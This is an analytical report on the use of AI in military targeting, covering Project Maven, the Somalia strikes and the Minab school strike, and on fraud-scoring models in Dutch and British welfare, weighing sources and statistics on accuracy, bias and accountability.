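The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to Nordot's account of the tests, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says accuracy can also drop below 30% in desert, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

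These figures are years old, and engineers have had time since then to retrain the models. Officials who spoke about Maven's work in Iran gave target counts and time savings but no error rate. The tests measured whether software could name an object in an image, so some online articles are wrong to present 60% as the accuracy of American strikes in Iran. A strike also depends on other intelligence, on the people who check the target and on whether the object is a lawful target. The White House's list of targets in Iran includes about 1,450 industrial sites, and the ability to recognise tanks is of little use in finding factories.

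It is unclear what kind of error the other 40% were. If Maven was shown 100 tanks and missed 40, those false negatives would endanger soldiers more than civilians. If it labelled 100 objects as tanks and 40 were tractors and buses, any of those false positives could lead to a wrongful strike.

A model's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, also depends on where it is used. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model detects 60% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. In an armoured column with 800 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, it flags 480 tanks and 4 other vehicles, a precision of 99%. On city roads with 5 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, it flags 3 tanks and about 20 other vehicles, a precision of 13%. Officers made a similar point when they told Manson they would accept more risk from algorithms at sea than in a city.

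The soldiers' 84% also leaves out speed, which makes it a slightly unfair benchmark for the software. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a man in a video, while Maven found him in less than a second.

Speed makes human review harder. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the agency in charge of Maven, said the system could support 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. He also said a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

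### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes, which draw heavily on local media. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main numbers, and the last row of the table is based on them.

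| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were far more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from an increase in that rate.

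The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The proportions, one in seven earlier strikes and slightly more than one in five later ones, represent about 9 and 32 strikes. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap at least as large roughly one time in five.

The evidence for these alleged deaths also varies in quality. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimums in the new analysis total 104 for only four years, so it probably counts weaker claims that the older estimate left out. The Intercept (2020) reported that 31 of 61 alleged incidents since 2007 had either US military confirmation or at least two credible sources found by Airwars.

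A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both strikes and deaths without any AI. The looser rules also covered the last nine months of the "before" period, so a better test would compare those months with the period after December, when the rules were similar but Maven had arrived.

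The operators at Baledogle disconnected Maven when it first arrived, and public accounts do not show when they began to rely on it. The number of strikes it assisted is classified. The Pentagon acknowledged in an inquiry that a 2018 strike killed a woman and a child, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023), but nobody can judge Maven by this strike without knowing whether the crew used it.

Shabibi admits that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the numbers support this. But Maven could still have reduced harm. If the new rules would have led to 100 deaths without it, 79 would be an improvement.

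Repeating the exercise for today's strikes would be even harder, because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counts 106 acknowledged strikes in Somalia by 3 December 2026.

### Whether better detection saves civilians

Maven's supporters argue that better detection should protect civilians, because tired analysts miss or misread things. They point to a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and did not use Maven. One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another, who saw US forces hit their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to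 protecting civilians in war.

The argument is plausible for people nobody has noticed, such as a family in the next courtyard. It is less convincing for Kabul, where the Americans had already found the car but were wrong about who was driving it. Maven is also partly meant to increase the number of strikes, so deaths per strike would have to fall enough to offset the increase. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25.

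### The van near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was going home from work at an olive press in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most American surveillance was aimed at the hideout. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Aircraft hit the van and fired again at the men as they fled. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

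In 2020 the Pentagon rejected the claim that the men were civilians, saying they had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. The broadcaster NPR sued for the confidential report, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes its contents. The van drove 165 metres towards American troops before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired about 15 metres in front of it, which at 15 miles per hour would have given the driver two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign of weapons on board, but the reviewers could not determine its cause. They apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but the military later found no record that anyone had written one.

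The reviewers also complained that photographs of the burnt van lacked metadata, the hidden record of when and where someone took a picture. Most social media companies remove it automatically. An Airwars researcher writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that Airwars had found no request for metadata in about 1,300 earlier reviews.

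According to WFDD, the military opened a second review after NPR's reporting and said in 2024 that it was nearly finished. Barakat's lawyer had sent receipts showing that Barakat was transporting olives in the days before the attack. Barakat said he was still waiting for an acknowledgement and could not find work because of his injuries. Shabibi reports that the military never released the review's result.

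NPR's account of the Pentagon report does not mention Maven, so the evidence for the software's role comes from Manson's reporting. If she is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which a test of object recognition would count as a success. People then had to judge who was inside, and they did so within about a minute, in the dark.

Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and says that none has investigated the technology used to select the target. This omission became a problem in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who died in February 2024 when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The United States attacked more than 85 targets that night, and a senior official said Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

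When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. Manson has heard the argument that Maven could make strikes easier to audit because it tags every piece of data, but that would work only if the military kept the record and investigators consulted it. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not explain the strike. His brother says they received no compensation.

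## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and an American target database still listed it as part of the base about ten years after it became a school. News reports have blamed human error, old data and AI, sometimes in contradictory headlines. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by mid-October, so unnamed officials are the main source for what happened within the military.

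### The attack and the death toll

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. After the bombing of Tehran began at about 9:40, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their father was on his way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

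A wounded teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and another less than a minute later, according to Airwars's record of the strike (2026). A Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap, in which staff moved pupils into the prayer room for safety before a missile struck there too. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. AP found from satellite images that the attack had also struck at least five other buildings in the compound.

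The reported death toll rose quickly and later fell. Iranian state media reported 40 deaths within hours, about 150 by the next day, and eventually 168. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026) reported in March that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations had spoken of at least 175. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor announced a final count of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars checked names against independent sources and identified 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as the upper limit. A UN fact-finding mission counted 178 dead in two strikes on the day the school was hit, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

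The later figures of 156 and 157 are the most reliable. The Iranian government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, so it had no obvious reason to reduce its own count, and Airwars reached almost the same number by a different method. American senators still repeated the figure of 175 in a letter in July.

### How the mistake lasted ten years

The school was one of more than 30 that Iran set up under the same name for families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces, or to other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the town. All the pupils were civilians, regardless of their parents' jobs.

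Satellite images show the building's separation from the base over time. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), covers the earliest changes, and Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) covers the most recent. A Bloomberg investigation examined the years between. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised that investigation for a partisan newsletter.

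| Date | What images or records showed |
|---|---|
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school gets entrances of its own |
| 2017 | The dividing walls appear complete, and a play area is visible |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes that the site has changed |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | People stand in front of the school |
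| February 2026 | The American target database still lists a military site |

The analyst's 2019 note should have corrected the record, but it was entered in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office criticised the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At this stage, which involved no machine learning, someone would have had to read the note in one system and copy it into the other to correct the entry.

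Officials reviewed the building again several times. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If the reviewers compared the building's entry mainly with the file it came from, it would have passed each review.

Old images are only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. By then, the pitch and playground markings were visible from space. Unless the military's imagery was much worse than the commercial images, a person checking it for signs of a school could have found them.

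The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff knew these lists were out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped updates. Either the school was missing from the lists or nobody checked them before the strike.

### The warnings before the strike

The last opportunities to catch the error came as the war approached. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets and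 prompted users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If they are right, the commanders did not know this building was a school, but they knew some of their records might be wrong and had a procedure for finding out which. That would be a more serious failing than unknowingly relying on a bad record.

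Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. No official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

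Reviewers had passed the building repeatedly in years when they were not rushed, so more time alone would not necessarily have saved the school. Time would have helped if staff had used it to act on the warnings and re-examine the site. Public information would have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### Competing accounts of AI's role

Within days, people suspected that AI was to blame, partly because the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of the Maven Smart System. On 18 March the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably come from a list that Central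 Command, the headquarters running the war, had compiled over decades. They said AI was used mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the people who studied the images and kept the list had missed the school.

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation had listed overreliance on AI among several causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike overstates the findings he summarises.

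Bloomberg's sources were in a better position than Semafor's to know what happened. They were officials who had taken part in an inquiry that interviewed the people involved. Semafor published its article less than three weeks after the strike, and much of it describes what planners would normally have done. But the public cannot read the inquiry's report, and "overreliance on AI" could refer to several failures.

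The evidence that AI chose the school as a target is weak. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Klare cites senior officials who said the military relied on Maven to identify its most important targets. Neither report shows that the software picked out this building. The false entry probably dates from when the site was converted, before Project Maven began in 2017. If so, people misclassified the building without Maven's help. The software may still have moved the entry up the list or matched it with a missile, but only the system's logs could show whether it did.

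There is better evidence that AI made the pace of the campaign possible. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven shortened the work on target lists, and the military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A faster campaign acts on a database's errors sooner. If one entry in 1,000 described a civilian building as a military one (an invented rate), an air force that hit 50 targets a day would strike such a building about once every 20 days, while one that hit 1,000 a day would on average strike one on the first day. Still, commanders decided how many targets to attack and how soon, and they may not have needed Maven to work through a list prepared in advance.

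Bloomberg's report also supports the claim that staff trusted AI to catch the error, which would be a case of automation bias. The claim is specific and comes from people close to the investigation, but they are unnamed, and it is unclear how many staff trusted AI in this way or whether any of them handled the Minab file.

Semafor's account makes such a misunderstanding easier to imagine. The military experts it cited said that human reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the day or two before a strike would normally ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images for changes. Under that practice, the software runs only after a person becomes suspicious. If some staff thought the software would raise the alarm first, they were waiting for an alert that depended on someone requesting the check.

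Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search public sources faster than people can. He may be right about what the technology could do, but it could only have helped if someone had set Maven up to run these checks, and his argument doesn't show that anyone had.

The belief that Maven would flag old data is harder to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings about old data did appear. The warnings may have come from another program. They may also have been too general, marking many files as old without identifying the one that contradicted the satellite images. Users who see the same alert on hundreds of entries learn to dismiss it. The two accounts suggest different remedies, since better software would help only if commanders heeded its warnings.

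Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that investigators found. The change suggests that such a check was feasible and that Maven previously lacked it or had a weaker version. Whether Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier depends on its contract and on what it told the military that Maven could do.

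No one has accepted responsibility for the data. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the target database, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, did not address them directly and described its analysts' work as thorough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that the command carrying out a strike has a duty to verify its intelligence and no excuse for failing to do so. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Maven therefore sped up a process that had already lost many of the specialists who might have questioned the data.

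### The investigation

President Trump at first blamed Iran, although video showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran is not known to have. Israel's military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Within two weeks, the US opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). As of June, the US military had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base.

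The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. Cohen's sources said that analysts finished the first two within a week, enough to show that the United States had hit the school. In the last stage, the DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence to explain what happened. The sources said this last stage almost always follows soon after a notable strike, but that no one had ordered it by early July. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

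That source also suggested a motive, saying senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened after the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The DIA's last-stage assessment of those strikes had contradicted Trump's claim that they "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. The alleged motive is plausible but rests on one unnamed person. The effect of the delay is clearer. The interviews could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake, but Central Command restricted the findings to a handful of officers while the bombing continued.

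A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it for further review. The official who defended the delay told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps. That may well be true, but after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, AP notes, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

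The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Officials who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran, which would make Minab unusual partly because it has an investigation.

Congress has repeatedly asked for the report. In March more than 120 Democratic members questioned the Pentagon about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran. In June senators added a clause to the annual defence bill to block much of the travel money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he handed over the unredacted investigation, according to an AP report carried by WOKV, a local broadcaster. A letter of 13 July, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), demanded the full text and a plan to prevent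 another such strike. Kaine asked separately how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

### The finding of a possible war crime

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard is lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict, and the finding does not bind any state. The mission relied on interviews, satellite images, video and outside specialists. It had no access to the Pentagon's files, because the United States did not answer its requests for information and meetings in June.

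The experts concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This ruled out a missile that had strayed from the base. There could still have been a mistake about what the building was, since a precise weapon will hit the wrong place if given the wrong coordinates. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the United States acted "wilfully", which in this context included recklessness. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable and described the failure to identify it as "beyond mere negligence".

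If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, that would strengthen the case for recklessness by showing that they knew of the risk. Their reliance on Maven might help either side. Officers could argue that they honestly believed the software had checked the data. A prosecutor could reply that they had no good reason to believe this, particularly if nobody had told them the software did so.

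The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Pentagon's own report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump in June whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. The UN mission called for full reparations to victims, but there is no public record that the United States has paid the families in Minab or that the military has disciplined anyone over the strike.

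## Fraud risk scores in welfare: the Dutch childcare benefits affair and later systems

The Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and demanded money that many of them could not repay. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose whose applications to check. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The affair also led to a published inquiry, an admission by the government and compensation, none of which has yet followed the strike on Minab. Since the affair, Amsterdam and the British government have tested whether an agency can score claimants fairly, with discouraging results in Amsterdam and mixed ones in Britain.

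### How the Dutch model scored parents

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3% for families with high incomes to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a parent may owe money back without having done anything wrong. From 2011 the government adopted much harsher measures against fraud in the scheme, and in 2013 the tax administration introduced its "risk classification model".

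Much of the public evidence about the model comes from a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on that report and on parliamentary documents. Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It used several dozen weighted risk factors. An application received one or more points for each factor whose criteria it met, and the total was its risk score. The model was also self-learning, meaning it could adjust to new cases without a programmer changing it. The administration automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

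One of the model's factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. The model treated all foreign nationalities alike, but that is a weak defence, because whether a parent had Dutch citizenship still affected their score.

The official who reviewed an application received no information about why it had scored highly, but could still label the parent a fraudster over any error, however small. The administration asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but often refused to say what was missing or wrong.

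### From a flag to a ruinous debt

According to the data protection authority, a flag immediately stopped payments, before an official had established that anything was wrong. The model's score alone therefore did some harm, since a parent who relied on the benefit to pay for childcare could lose it.

The largest debts came from the recovery rules. The administration could reclaim everything a parent had received, and end future payments, because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the cost. For example, a family with a €10,000 childcare bill might receive €9,600 and owe the remaining €400 itself. If it paid only €300, it would have to repay the full €9,600, whereas a proportionate rule might reclaim something close to the missing €100. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe €3,330, because it had received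 less.

Another rule made these debts harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the administration automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether this was true. Parents with this on their record could not repay in instalments. Both families in the example would have owed more than €3,000. The administration also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to pursue doubtful debts.

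Officials also searched for fraud by nationality without using the model's scores. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They investigated at least 97% of these applicants only because they shared the suspects' nationality. Officials also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The searches may have skewed the model's training records, but public documents do not show by how much.

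These practices did different kinds of harm. The recovery rules would have ruined parents over small mistakes even if the administration had chosen applications by lottery, though those parents would have been less likely to be foreign. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents actually owed, wrongly flagged families would still have lost payments for a time, but most would not have faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

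### The inquiry and the compensation

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble. The national ombudsman reported in 2017 on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The wider public learned of the affair in 2018, but parliament did not appoint an investigative committee until July 2020.

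The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The committee blamed harsh policies and rigid readings of the law as well as the tax administration's conduct. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that the administration had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. Amnesty International cites a January 2021 newspaper report that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

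The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money. The 42,000 figure does not measure how many people the model flagged or how many the government had recognised as victims. Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the payments, and officials expected some parents to wait years. Parents could receive the money without learning whether their nationality had contributed to their risk scores, and Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did nothing to redress discrimination.

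### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021 Amsterdam began work on a welfare fraud model that was supposed to avoid such discrimination. The year before, a court had stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance, and an employee of the city's enforcement department checked those it flagged. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model was trained on historical data with 15 data points per application.

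None of the 15 factors was a sensitive characteristic such as nationality, according to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The post describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates how much each factor adds to a score. An official could therefore, in principle, see why an application had scored highly, which the tax administration's officials could not do with their system.

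Although the model did not use sensitive characteristics, it unfairly targeted migrants and men in early tests. The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

An invented example shows how a common form of reweighting works. Staff marked 80 of 200 past applications from migrants (40%) and 120 of 800 from other people (15%) as suspicious, for an overall rate of 20%. To give both groups that rate, the developers count each suspicious migrant case as half a case and each suspicious case in the other group as one and a third. They adjust the weights of the unsuspicious cases in the opposite direction to keep each group the same size. The weighted training data then contain the equivalent of 40 suspicious cases among 200 migrants and 160 among 800 other people, so being a migrant no longer predicts suspicion in those data.

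The city's entry in the register listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, based on an analysis of age, country of birth and nationality. But MIT Technology Review, one of three outlets that investigated the project, reports that when staff tried the model on real applications, it was biased against women and Dutch nationals instead. It also reports that the city found the model ineffective. The Rainforest Journalism Fund writes that the remaining bias led the city to scrap the system.

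Reweighting could have caused part of the reversal. In the example, it makes suspicious cases from the majority count for a third more, so the model learns more from any mistakes staff made in those cases. Correcting for nationality can also leave a bias between men and women unchanged or make it worse. New applicants may also differ from past ones, so a model that looks balanced on old data may be unbalanced in use.

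Outsiders could examine these failures because Amsterdam was unusually open. In response to a public records request, the city released several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The case is strong evidence that careful design is not enough to prevent such failures, but it covers only one model in one city. It also does not show that it is fairer to have staff choose which applications to investigate, as they do without Smart Check. The model had learned from past choices of that kind. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported.

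### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), by contrast, kept its model despite finding disparities. The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first regular payment. This made advances attractive to fraudsters, and auditors reported in 2020 around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million.

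DWP's public record of the model describes a classifier, trained on the outcomes of past requests, that sorts requests into high risk and not high risk. The department withholds the model's name and version. A request with a high score goes to an official, who decides whether to pay.

The department also mixes in a random sample of requests, including some with low risk scores. Officials see neither the risk score nor whether a request came from the model or the random sample. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, but it does not protect claimants from officials' own prejudices.

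An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document under freedom-of-information law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, then concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department promised to publish its analyses.

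The resulting report, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups and how often officials then refused to pay the flagged requests. The department treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct, so the second comparison measures the model's precision. A value of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

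| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
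| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older people are the clearest sign of a fault in the model. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although its flags for the older group were much less likely to be right. The figure for people over 65 is even more extreme, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The nationality result is harder to judge. Flags on non-UK nationals were about as reliable as flags on UK nationals, so the model treated the two groups equally by one common standard. But it flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, which means honest non-UK claimants were also more likely to be checked.

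These two standards of fairness conflict whenever fraud is more common in one group's requests than in another's. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 requests, with 40 frauds in the first and 20 in the second. A model catches half the frauds in each group, and a fifth of the requests it flags in each group are fraudulent. It wrongly flags 80 of the 960 honest requests in the first group (8.3%) and 40 of the 980 in the second (4.1%). Retraining could make the model more accurate and lower both rates, but as long as it makes mistakes, it could not equalise them without giving up equal precision or equal detection, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

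The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model because of concerns about nationality. It took no further action after receiving assurances that nationality was not a risk factor, according to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That would distinguish the British model from the Dutch one, but the disparity could still arise because other details of a claim can vary with nationality.

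The department's own test is also too lenient, because it counts a result as good whenever both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, however far apart they are. Couples pass because the model flagged them slightly less often than single claimants and its flags on them were correct far less often. If 20% of flags on single claimants were correct, fewer than 5% of those on couples were, which suggests that the model flagged far too many couples. The department could not test for bias by sex, race or disability as the law defines it, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

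The assessment concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that the department should keep using the model but retrain it. The consequences of a flag are milder than in the Netherlands. Flagged requests that officials approved were delayed by a median of one day. A refusal does not end the underlying claim, and the person can ask for another advance. These figures leave out honest people whom officials wrongly refused, because the department counts every refusal as a correct flag.

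### What the British model achieves

The department's strongest evidence for the model is that requests it flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be refused as those in the random sample. This ratio does not show the model's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £800 million paid. If the true figure were £60 million, or 7.5%, and a similar share of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flags would be correct. If fraud were less common, precision would be lower.

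The model saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top civil servant. Advances fraud has fallen by far more than that since 2020, so most of the fall must have other causes, unless the model deterred many people from attempting fraud. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole for the fall.

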